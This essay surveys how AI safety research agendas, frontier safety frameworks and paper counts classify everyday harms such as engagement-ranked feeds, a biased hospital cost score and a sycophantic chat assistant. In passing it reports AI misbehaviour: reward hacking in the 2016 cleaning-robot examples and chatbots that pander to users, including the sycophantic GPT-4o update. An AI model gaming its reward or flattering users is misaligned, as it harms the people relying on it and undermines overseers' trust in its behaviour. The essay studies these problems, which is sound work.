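Developers have records of total use, which incident databases lack and which are needed to calculate rates of harm. Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's records to estimate what share of conversations with Claude had potential for harm. Social media companies could calculate similar rates from their own records, but outside researchers would need access to those records to check the results.

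## How safety research lists these problems

Incident databases record past harm. Safety researchers also publish agendas of problems for the field to work on. A harm missing from all of these agendas can still get attention elsewhere, but the people who design new training methods and tests are less likely to hear about it. An engagement-ranked feed and the health-care tool that scored patients by cost are useful test cases, because both kinds of system are in everyday use and can do harm without being especially powerful.

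### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues illustrated their 2016 list with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. They sorted five problems by where the design went wrong.

| Origin | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess |
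| The objective is right but too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone because it can't ask about every object |
| The objective is right but learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| The objective is right but learning goes wrong | Distribution shift | Clean an office with harsh materials that suited a factory |

A harmful feed fits several of these. Under reward hacking, the paper describes Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops tracking a goal once a system strongly optimises the measure. For example, a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies might pour bleach down the drain. The paper also describes an advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type, so that a brief burst of clicks makes an ad permanently dominant. This resembles the popularity rankings that D'Ignazi and colleagues tested. But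 Amodei and colleagues expected such loops to do little damage in simple systems, because developers could catch the problem in testing or replace the system after bad results, "leading only to a temporary loss of revenue". Developers would not get that warning from a loop that raises revenue while harming users.

The feed's effects on politics fit better under side effects. An objective that covers one aspect of the world gives no weight to the rest. One remedy is to penalise a system by d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the present state of its surroundings, sᵢ, and their starting state, s₀. The paper points out that such a system would also resist changes made by other people, and suggests comparing the present with what would have happened if the system had done very little. For a feed, "very little" is hard to define. A chronological feed is an obvious candidate, but on Facebook it showed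 people more untrustworthy content.

Scalable oversight covers the gap between quick reactions and considered judgement. The designer might want to know how happy a user would be after studying the result for hours, but has to rely on signals that are easier to collect, such as whether the user seems happy at first glance. Clicks and thumbs-up ratings are signals of this kind. One proposed remedy is to train a model to predict the considered judgement from a few examples. Ranking posts by predicted survey answers uses the same idea.

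The health-care tool is harder to classify. Its objective was wrong, and the paper discusses designers who must reward what they can measure. But Goodhart's law doesn't quite describe the failure, because spending and illness had already diverged for Black patients before any optimisation. Discrimination comes up only near the end, where the paper lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems, gives each a question or two, and says that many of them overlap with accidents. A researcher could therefore study the tool as a faulty objective or as a fairness problem, but the paper gives detailed research directions only for the faulty objective.

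According to the paper, systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, usually have limited potential to cause harm. But the health-care tool only recommended patients to doctors, who corrected very little of its error.

Distribution shift most clearly matches a failure in real hospitals. If the mix of patients changes, developers can weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), where p₀(x) and p*(x) are the shares of patients with recorded characteristics x in training and in use. For example, if people over 80 make up 10% of the training records but 30% of patients at a new hospital, each of their records gets a weight of 3 and every other record gets a weight of 0.78. This works only if patients with the same x have the same chance of sepsis in both places, an assumption that Amodei and colleagues call very strong and untestable. Developers can instead assume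 that the overall rate of sepsis changes but the characteristics of patients who have it do not. The earlier calculation about Amsterdam's welfare model makes the same kind of assumption.

### Rare disasters and the well-being of users

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the list. It defined safety research as machine learning research that makes adopting the technology more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks. Long-tail risks are rare but extreme events, such as the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes.

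The agenda has four parts. *Robustness* means withstanding unusual events and deliberate attacks. *Monitoring* means detecting misuse, checking predictions and finding hidden abilities. *Alignment* means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. *Systemic safety* deals with hazards in the setting where people use a model.

Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly include feeds under alignment. They write that some platforms maximised clicks as an approximation of enjoyment, and unintentionally addicted many users and reduced their well-being. Later field experiments on adults don't support a claim this strong. Hendrycks and colleagues propose learning better measures of human values and aligning recommender systems with well-being instead of engagement.

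They expect this to be hard. What makes people happy now often conflicts with what makes them happy later, so a system that improves in small steps may settle on impulsive pleasures. Measuring long-term well-being also slows development. A team that judges each change to a feed after a week can run 52 consecutive tests a year, but one that waits six months can run only two.

The biased score again falls into two places, because the agenda lists fairness among the values that systems should learn but leaves research on fairness and privacy to related fields, which it strongly supports. One of its monitoring goals, calibration, could even make the health-care tool look safe. A model is *calibrated* if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The tool would probably have passed this check, because calibration measures whether a model's predictions are accurate, not whether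 it predicts the right thing.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that the 2021 agenda takes a wider view of safety than the 2016 one because it includes monitoring and systemic effects. But the two systemic projects the 2021 agenda describes would use machine learning to defend against cyberattacks and to help political and military leaders make better decisions. Neither would help a hospital that ranks patients by cost. Hendrycks and colleagues say the section on these projects is not exhaustive and suggest that it could also include tools to help regulators audit companies.

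### What a flawed objective leaves out

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss business incentives, warning that companies may set goals that don't serve the public and that competition leads firms to cut corners, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. They then turn to the technical problems that would remain even if society resolved these issues and chose ideal goals. From that point on, they treat the harmful feed as a problem of measuring and optimising well-being.

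Restating the problem this way lets researchers work on it without any influence over a social media company. They can collect data on well-being, train a model and test it. A method that works for feeds may also work for chat assistants. Amodei and colleagues similarly argued that bad objectives have general causes and aren't just mistakes by incompetent designers. The health-care study supports their argument, since changing the label helped even though the health system still spent less on Black patients.

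But a better objective helps only if the people in charge choose to use it. Suppose feed A produces 100 units of engagement and 40 of well-being per user, and feed B produces 90 and 60. If the company earns $1 per unit of engagement, it will prefer B only if it values a unit of well-being at more than 50 cents. Researchers can measure the extra well-being, but they can't make the company care about it, as a fine, a court ruling or a loss of users might. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that better measures will let companies and policymakers give systems better goals, but whether a company adopts them depends on the incentives that the agenda sets aside.

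Institutions can also limit how much a better objective helps. In the hypothetical housing office, a label for urgency would not have added a repair crew or stopped the council from judging the office by its number of complaints.

### Real accidents and the 2016 vocabulary

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper from 2020, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested the 2016 list against real failures. They took three of the five problems and found incidents that fit each definition.

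The examples for safe exploration are the fatal Uber crash of 2018 and a fatal Tesla crash in 2016. Both companies were gathering training data on public roads, so failures were to be expected and safety measures needed to contain them. In both cases, people did not use a safety feature as intended. Uber's test driver had been distracted by a phone. Federal investigators found that managers could review drivers' behavior afterwards but "rarely did so", and blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could override Autopilot at any time, a property that safety researchers call safe interruptibility. But he had come to rely on the system too much, and it did not monitor his attention well.

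For side effects, Raji and Dobbe chose the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's recommendations that led to a lawsuit accusing Netflix of exposing subscribers' private viewing records. They point out that the people who control a system can knowingly benefit from something that harms others. The subscribers could sue because American law gives video records unusually strong protection. Raji and Dobbe thought that screen addiction among young people, which carried less legal risk, had not yet meaningfully influenced companies' decisions. The trials and settlement involving Meta suggest that this has begun to change.

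Raji and Dobbe's example of scalable oversight is a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws prevented access to patient records, so the system learned from treatment guidelines and published studies instead. It adapted poorly to new evidence. For example, regulators approved a breakthrough drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors' guidelines for lung cancer changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. When the project ended, doctors still didn't trust the tool enough to use it on patients. A better proxy might have helped, but they also suggest that some tasks don't suit machine learning. Watson did better with genetic data, which are structured and recorded consistently.

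The 2016 vocabulary therefore described part of what went wrong in each case, but did not cover neglected procedures, unequal power or the decision to use machine learning at all. It also left out harm done while building a system, such as the exploitation of poorly paid workers who label disturbing material.

Some of the cases match the 2016 paper's problems only loosely. In that paper, safe exploration mainly concerns a system that tries risky actions in order to learn, whereas in the car crashes the companies took the risk. Raji and Dobbe also chose their cases to illustrate an argument, so they can't be used to estimate how often organisations rather than algorithms are to blame. Amodei and colleagues could fairly reply that they set out to list problems for machine learning researchers, not to explain every accident. Still, solving all five problems would not have made Uber's managers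 check on their drivers.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

*System safety* is a branch of engineering that developed around complex technology such as aircraft and nuclear plants. It treats safety as a property of machines, people and rules working together. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the lessons of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, to AI.

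One of her lessons is that reliable parts are neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives an example of each. An accurate facial recognition system can reliably help someone persecute a minority. A weather model that is sometimes wrong can be safe in aviation, because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes.

Leveson's method describes whoever or whatever controls a process by four conditions:

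- **Goal:** the controller has objectives and also safety limits that it must enforce.
- **Action:** it can change the state of the process.
- **Observation:** it can find out what state the process is in.
- **Model:** it has an adequate picture of how the process works.

Dobbe uses these conditions to analyse the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell into debt or lost their homes. The authorities could act on the system's risk scores, but the scores relied on illegitimate inputs, nobody had modelled how a false accusation affects a family, and there were no safeguards against false accusations. Modelling those effects would have shown that families needed a proper way to contest an accusation. A more accurate fraud score would have reduced false accusations but still left families without one.

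The same approach applies to predictive policing. If researchers study the model together with the patrols that produce the crime records, they can see the feedback loop before deployment, whereas a fairness test on the model's output alone would miss it.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, extend the criticism to current safety research. They argue that it mostly tries to improve components, through better models, benchmarks, filters and alignment training, but that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. They classify the health-care tool as a failure of risk perception because, they write, its developers worried about bias but did not see that using cost as a proxy hid it. They also count incentives as hazards in their own right, so the business model of an engagement-ranked feed is part of the system that engineers must make safe.

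This fills the main gap in the earlier lists but makes the work harder to define and test. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety posts and rewards for habitual critics. A company can create such a post and ignore the person in it, much as Uber had a way to monitor its drivers and seldom used it. Kroll and colleagues recognise this danger, since they criticise companies for carrying out audits and paperwork without checking whether these reduce risk, but their own proposals need the same check.

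In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues proposed dividing the testing into three layers: what a model can produce, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. For a chat assistant, the first layer might be a test of whether it endorses a false belief, and the second an experiment like Ibrahim's three-week study. A feed's influence on what publishers write belongs to the third layer, and no test of individual posts or users could detect it.

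### The current lists

More recent agendas concentrate on *general-purpose AI*, meaning systems such as chat assistants that can do a wide range of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, as did the first full edition, published in January 2025. According to Dobbe, the 2025 edition listed bias, unreliability and loss of control under malfunctions. Its systemic risks included effects on jobs, market concentration, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. It listed manipulation of public opinion under malicious use, a category that would not have covered a feed that spread hostility without anyone intending it.

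Dobbe objects to the 2025 edition's description of harm from malfunctions as unintended. Ordinary users can't be expected to foresee a malfunction, but developers can once the pattern is known. He is right about who should be responsible, although a harm can be foreseen and still be unintended. He also concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because more general systems bring more complexity and hazards. His weather example weakens that conclusion, since it shows that people can use an unreliable component safely if the system around it is good enough. The example does support his more modest advice to prefer simpler tools where safety is critical.

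*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) combines many existing research agendas, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US standards agency NIST. More than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed the draft. The paper covers only technical research, in three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. It lists chatbots that learn to pander to users as an example of reward hacking and unintended consequences. It also calls for field tests of AI's effects on polarization, inequality and mental health, and says that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient.

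*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) updated this list in July 2026. It added a fourth area, society's resilience to failures and misuse, and gave much more attention to harm to users' mental health. Its priorities include measuring and preventing sycophancy, monitoring for vulnerable users, and releasing systems gradually while studying their effects on mental health, as in clinical trials. It uses the GPT-4o update to illustrate a general weakness of testing, which is that a model can behave worse than the worst behaviour testers find.

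The table shows where the three kinds of system would go on each list.

| List | Engagement-ranked feed | Health-care score | Sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Reward hacking, side effects or scalable oversight | Wrong objective; fairness is a related problem | Reward hacking or scalable oversight |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Alignment, with well-being as the goal | Alignment; fairness research left to others | Alignment, as gaming of human approval |
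| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Outside its focus on general-purpose AI | Outside its focus on general-purpose AI | Malfunction |
| Bengio and colleagues | Out of scope as a narrow system | Out of scope as a narrow system | A named priority |

The newest agendas therefore cover chat assistants more than the older ones did, and feeds and scores less. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude narrow systems, such as self-driving cars. Some of the research they want could still help with feeds. They describe the study of AI's effects on society as "greatly under-emphasized", and cite Weidinger's work on risks that tests of individual systems might miss. They also mention an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before the mainstream press reported on it. Researchers could look for early signs of harm from feeds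 in the same way.

The 2026 consensus also takes up part of the system-safety criticism. Bengio and colleagues write that developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with existing methods, and they want research into why organisations fail to apply them. They say better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. But they leave AI policy research out of scope, so the agenda offers little to researchers working out what those incentives should be.

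## How safety research sets priorities among them

A list of research problems doesn't tell anyone which to work on first. Many safety researchers choose by three criteria from the effective altruism movement, whose members use them to compare causes as different as malaria and nuclear war. *Scale* is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, *tractability* is how much of it extra effort would solve, and *neglectedness* is how little effort it gets now. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation in the movement, defines them so that they multiply:

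good done by one more person = (good done by solving the whole problem) × (share solved by 1% more effort) × (percentage that one person adds to the effort).

One more person adds 1% to a field of 100 people but only 0.01% to a field of 10,000. If 1% more effort solves the same share of the problem in both fields, a newcomer does as much good in the smaller field as in the larger one, even if the smaller field's problem is a hundredth the size.

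Some researchers add a fourth criterion, which is whether the work would also make AI systems more capable. A technique that helps a model infer what people want also makes it a better product, and could lead to dangerous systems sooner.

### A certain harm and an unlikely catastrophe

The *expected loss* from a risk is its probability multiplied by the loss if it happens. Suppose that patients are certain to lose 1 million years of healthy life over ten years because of a flawed hospital score. In an AI catastrophe over the same period, the loss would be 10 billion years, but the probability is 1 in 1,000. (These numbers are invented.) The expected losses are 1 million and 10 million years, so the catastrophe looks ten times as important.

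A researcher choosing a project needs a third number, because the benefit of the project is

probability × loss × share of the risk that the project removes.

| Project | Expected loss (years) | Share removed | Years saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the hospital score | 1 million | 5% | 50,000 |
| Prevent the catastrophe (pessimistic guess) | 10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Prevent the catastrophe (optimistic guess) | 10 million | 1% | 100,000 |

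The two projects are equally good if the second removes 0.5% of the risk of catastrophe. If it removes less, the researcher should fix the score, even though the score is the smaller problem.

People who argue publicly about priorities often consider only the size of the risk. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) recounts an interview in which Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, answered a question about present dangers such as biometric surveillance by saying that after human extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't show that another project on extinction would do more good than another project on surveillance.

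People who worry about catastrophe can reply that 1 in 1,000 is far too low. If the probability is 10%, the expected loss is 1 billion years, and the project needs to remove only 0.005% of the risk to match the hospital project. Counting future generations lowers that figure much further. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares this style of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. The comparison is fair when someone relies on tiny probabilities, but a 10% chance is not tiny.

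Measurement is the harder problem. Researchers can estimate how much a better label improves a hospital score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the manufacturer's data, but nobody can check whether a project has cut the probability of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.099%, the reduction in the table's optimistic guess. Yet choosing that guess over the pessimistic one reverses the ranking.

### Recommender systems as a cause

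In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Vendrov and Nixon applied the three criteria to recommender systems. They wanted these systems to serve what users would choose with more information and time to think, and argued that working toward this was among the best causes an effective altruist could take up.

Vendrov and Nixon based their estimate of the direct benefit of better recommendations on the time people spend on large platforms, about 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million years of human time every year. Improving that time by 1% would gain 1 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) annually, where one QALY is a year in full health. They said the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower, and Vendrov added a note expressing "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything".

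Vendrov and Nixon put more weight on technical spillover. Making a feed serve its users and making a much more capable AI system safe both require learning people's values from language and getting the most out of scarce human feedback. Both systems also have to resist manipulation, which feeds constantly face from governments and marketers. Researchers can use a feed to test quickly whether an idea works on real people. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that solving the problem for recommenders would solve 1 to 10% of the problem for advanced AI. They converted their estimates into 80,000 Hours' scores, which can be added together because they are logarithmic.

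| Benefit | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better recommenders | 8 | 6 to 8 | 6 to 7 | 20 to 23 |
| Lower risk from advanced AI | 15 | 6 to 8 | 2 to 3 | 23 to 26 |

Two points on this scale represent roughly a factor of ten, so the three-point lead in the second row implies that the spillover is about 30 times as valuable as the direct benefit. By the estimates behind the scores, however, the two benefits are of similar size. Vendrov and Nixon thought the work would reduce AI risk by 0.01 to 0.1%, and they valued the whole risk at 3 billion QALYs a year, so the spillover is worth 300,000 to 3 million. They also thought that about 100 more people could solve at least half of the direct problem within a few years, which would be worth 500,000 to 1 million. The argument therefore depends more on the direct benefit than they supposed.

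The direct benefit also had the least evidence, according to critics. Rohin Shah went through the post's sources and was not convinced that recommenders caused a major problem. Shah argued that without a clear problem to fix, changing a system with billions of users could as easily do harm as good. In 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative". The 1% figure remains a guess. Later experiments detected no effect of ranking on general well-being, but they did not measure how much people's time on a platform could be improved.

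An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender made a more basic objection, asking how anyone would measure whether a recommender is aligned. The engineer added that Netflix earns money from subscriptions rather than viewing time, so it does well only if people think it is worth paying for. That defence is weaker for a feed funded by advertising.

Shah also doubted the spillover argument, because someone who mainly wants to make advanced AI safe should probably work on that directly. This objection is stronger now than in 2019 because chat assistants, like recommenders, get feedback from huge numbers of people and are much closer to the systems that worry safety researchers. Still, some ideas carried over. Carroll went from simulating how recommenders shift users' preferences to testing how a chatbot trained on approval treats vulnerable users. The two studies address much the same question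 in different systems, although researchers might have reached the second without the first.

Vendrov and Nixon thought the most serious objection to the spillover argument was that recommenders are not neglected, since companies will build better ones anyway if doing so is good for business. The post estimated that thousands of people worked on recommenders, but fewer than 100 worked full-time on serving users rather than increasing engagement. In its model, companies hold back until research shows that an aligned recommender is practical and profitable, and then invest heavily. Vendrov and Nixon guessed that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could bring that moment forward by three years. At 1 million QALYs a year, each researcher-year would be worth at least 20,000 QALYs, or nothing if companies would have invested at the same time anyway.

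Seven years later, the field is less neglected. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge alone tested five rankings on more than 9,000 people, and European regulators have opened cases against several platforms. But the wave of investment has not obviously arrived. In August 2026, X's ranking still gave a predicted reply ten times the weight of a like, and much of the pressure on platforms has come from courts and regulators. A commenter on the original post objected that this was "not a research problem, it's a coordination / political problem". That now looks at least half right. Political problems can be neglected too, but another machine learning researcher may not be the most useful person to work on them.

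Vendrov and Nixon recognised that their proposal could backfire. The ability to reduce anger in a feed also lets a company increase it, and a recommender that understands people's long-term goals can become harder to leave. They also worried that well-behaved recommenders might make the public too trusting of more powerful systems.

### Ratings in the Pragmatic AI Safety series

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) was written for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk. Its lead author, Hendrycks, later co-wrote a series of posts called Pragmatic AI Safety, which rated many of the same research areas. The series explicitly based its ratings on existential risk. They are shown here on a scale from 1 to 3.

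| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making models averse to power | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Automated moral philosophy | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Resistance to deliberate attacks | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Detecting anomalies | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretable uncertainty | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Detecting hidden "Trojan" behaviour | 3 | 2 | 2 |
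| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AI for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| AI for better political decisions | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Nine of the twelve areas get the top rating for importance, so the other two criteria account for most of the differences in priority. The ratings are also rough, since a "3" for neglectedness can mean that a handful of people work on an area or that nobody does.

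The series has no entry for recommenders, which the 2021 paper discussed under alignment, or for the general problem of systems that exploit a flawed proxy. It calls the latter "not clearly an area in its own right", because research on it looks like a mixture of resistance to attacks and anomaly detection. These omissions make sense for a list concerned with human survival, but they exclude the failure that the health-care score, the engagement-ranked feed and the GPT-4o update have in common.

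Hendrycks and the other contributors to the series also check whether work in each area would speed up AI capabilities. They argue that learning people's everyday preferences, such as liking a Netflix film, would do so, because people prefer smarter models and a model trained to satisfy them will tend to become smarter. They would rather teach models about lasting goods such as well-being, friendship and knowledge. By this standard, building a feed that ranks posts by predicted well-being would count as safety work, but improving a feed's predictions of what users enjoy would not. Using a survey question such as "Was this post worth your time?" falls in between.

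### Thresholds in frontier safety frameworks

AI companies also set priorities through *frontier safety frameworks*, which are published policies listing the model capabilities that trigger added safeguards. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" threshold for a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company says it won't release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

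METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The following totals come from its list of the risks in each policy.

| Risk | Policies that cover it |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical or other weapons of mass destruction | 11 |
| Cyberattacks, including malware | 11 |
| Automated AI research, autonomy or loss of control | 8 |
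| Manipulation | 2 |
| Discrimination | 2 |

METR does not list addiction, sycophancy or users' mental health among the main risks for any of the twelve policies, though a policy may still discuss them. The only two policies that cover discrimination are those of the chip maker NVIDIA and of Cohere, which sells AI to businesses. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, but not in these two, so no company in this comparison had a capability threshold for discrimination.

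Some details have changed since December 2025. For example, METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.1.

These documents began as voluntary commitments, but legislators now build on them, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable tiers of risk, defined partly by what models can do.

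Thresholds are poorly suited to everyday harms because they test what a model can do, and a model can cause harm without any dangerous ability, as the health-care algorithm did.

NVIDIA's policy shows how easily such systems can avoid close review even when a company has considered the risk of discrimination. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company rates each model from 1 to 5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest rating becomes the model's overall level. A frontier model gets a 5, which requires a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee. Recommendation engines get a 1 for capability, and entertainment gets a 1 for use. An engagement-ranked feed could therefore stay at level 1, where engineers only have to document their test results. A hospital score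 would get at least a 3 because of its setting. The policy lists "at-scale discrimination" as a hazard of frontier models, which NVIDIA said it was not developing.

The company also scores individual hazards, with a formula that weighs risks very differently from the expected-value calculation:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (difficulty of detection + unpredictability).

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and the other four terms from 0.5 to 2, so the maximum score is 64. A feed that is very likely to make politics permanently but gradually more hostile, in a way that is hard to detect and spread evenly across users, could score 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 20. A very unlikely catastrophe that is permanent, instant, hidden until it happens and random scores 1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 16. The feed scores higher because the formula has no term for how many people a hazard hurts or how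 badly, and because the most likely hazard can get only four times the weight of the least likely.

When it published its framework, Cohere (2025) said it was "not focused on speculative risks" but on the practical problems of businesses and governments. Its policy covers outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, along with malware and insecure code. This priority also makes commercial sense, because a bank or employer that buys Cohere's models could be sued over a discriminatory decision.

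The other ten companies have a reasonable defence. A framework for catastrophic risk does not list everything a company works on, and OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode to test for sycophancy and block releases over it. Discrimination is already illegal in many settings, whereas few laws covered AI-assisted weapons when companies wrote the first frameworks. But a promise outside the framework gets less scrutiny. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve companies only on how they manage catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria, many of them adapted from nuclear power, aviation and finance.

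### What researchers publish

Stated priorities may differ from the work people do. Three studies that counted published papers reached different conclusions about what safety research consists of, largely because they used different definitions of it.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tested the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for AI papers with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 candidates dated up to November 2023 and kept 383.

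Most of this work was practical. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training examples and corrupted images. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring and included research on explaining a model's decisions. The third dealt with systems whose purpose the designers had misunderstood. The smallest of the eight groups, on undesirable behaviour, contained the papers that discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering and should welcome people who don't share the field's more dramatic worries.

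The search terms help explain the result. Statisticians and engineers call any method that tolerates bad data "robust", so the search was bound to find many papers on noise. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out web forums and most preprints, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. They also rejected papers about one particular application that had no wider lessons, which could exclude a study of a single hospital's sepsis alerts. "Practical" in their results therefore mostly means concerned with technical reliability, and not necessarily with harm to people.

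Silva and Oduro defined safety research much more narrowly, as work mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. They had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, with a separate category for work on the robustness of ordinary models.

By this definition, the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, and safety overtook ethics in 2025. Only 11.3% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of ethics abstracts.

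Silva and Oduro's definitions partly explain that gap. They defined ethics research as research on harms to people and groups, so most of it was likely to mention such harms. They also placed social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. They did not count a safety abstract as mentioning harm to people if it mentioned only "harmful content" or catastrophic risk, even though a catastrophe would harm people.

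The kinds of evidence that researchers used are more informative, because the definitions of the two fields do not settle them in advance.

| Evidence used | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of a system | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Systems in real use | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Data from people taking part in a study | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| Automated metrics | 68.5% | 93.8% |

Safety researchers at these conferences almost never study a system in use. Ethics researchers do so more often, but in fewer than one paper in twenty. Neither group therefore does much direct research on the unintended consequences of deployed systems.

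Silva and Oduro, who focused particularly on racism, examined the titles and abstracts of 2,182 safety papers. Eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. They also found papers showing that some safety measures, including filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English. These harms are unintended consequences of safety work, but the papers' abstracts present them as ethics problems. The study could have missed discussions of race in the body of the papers.

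Under the narrow definition, interpretability, attacks that test a model's safeguards, and alignment training made up 72% of safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, covered scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk and keeping control of untrustworthy models, which doesn't fit the picture of a field preoccupied with catastrophe. Silva and Oduro argue that frontier frameworks decide which tests researchers build and which research gets funded. Their count gives this little support, at least for conference papers, because almost none of the papers study the risks in those frameworks. Companies and institutes may publish that work in reports, which the study excluded.

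Researchers also don't seem to follow the Pragmatic AI Safety ratings. The series gave transparency, which overlaps heavily with interpretability, the lowest possible ratings for neglectedness and tractability. Yet interpretability is the largest topic in the conference papers, with 35% of the total, so the low neglectedness rating was evidently accurate.

To see who does safety research, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 met their broad definition of safety research, which covers technical and policy work on harm and reliability before and after release. Company research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities.

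Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers had words in their titles or abstracts connected with high-risk uses of deployed systems, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with effects on people's behaviour, and none of these covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

These percentages are low partly because they are shares of all the generative AI papers, and only 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities' were about safety and reliability. The keyword lists can also miss relevant papers. The medical list included "hospital" and "clinician", but a paper that mentioned only patients would not have matched. The complete absence of work on addiction is harder to explain in these ways, since "addictive" was one of the search terms.

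Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk. A simpler explanation is that universities lack the usage records needed for such research, and counting papers can't distinguish between these explanations. Companies have the records but may not want to publish what they find. The data also end a month before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Since then, researchers at Anthropic have published studies of potential harm in more than a million real conversations, so company research on deployed assistants has grown in at least one area.

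The health-care study does not clearly fit any of the three definitions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would probably have excluded it because it was about one application and was not presented as work on "safe AI". Silva and Oduro cite it as part of the foundation of AI ethics. It falls outside the Strauss sample because the tool it examined was not generative AI. Most audits of social media feeds would be similarly hard to classify, so research on health-care tools or social media feeds could double without changing any of these studies' figures for safety.

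## Whether these harms belong within safety research

The definition of AI safety research influences which papers are counted as part of the field, what researchers read, whom they work with, which projects get money, and which experts governments consult for advice on "AI safety".

### Three definitions of the field

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) compares three definitions of the field. The *Safety Conception* includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI. The *Catastrophic Conception* limits the field, wholly or mainly, to catastrophic harm from future systems. The *Engineering Conception* includes only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

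The definitions give different answers about particular projects.

| Project | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a better label for a hospital score | In | Out | In, if the team uses engineering methods |
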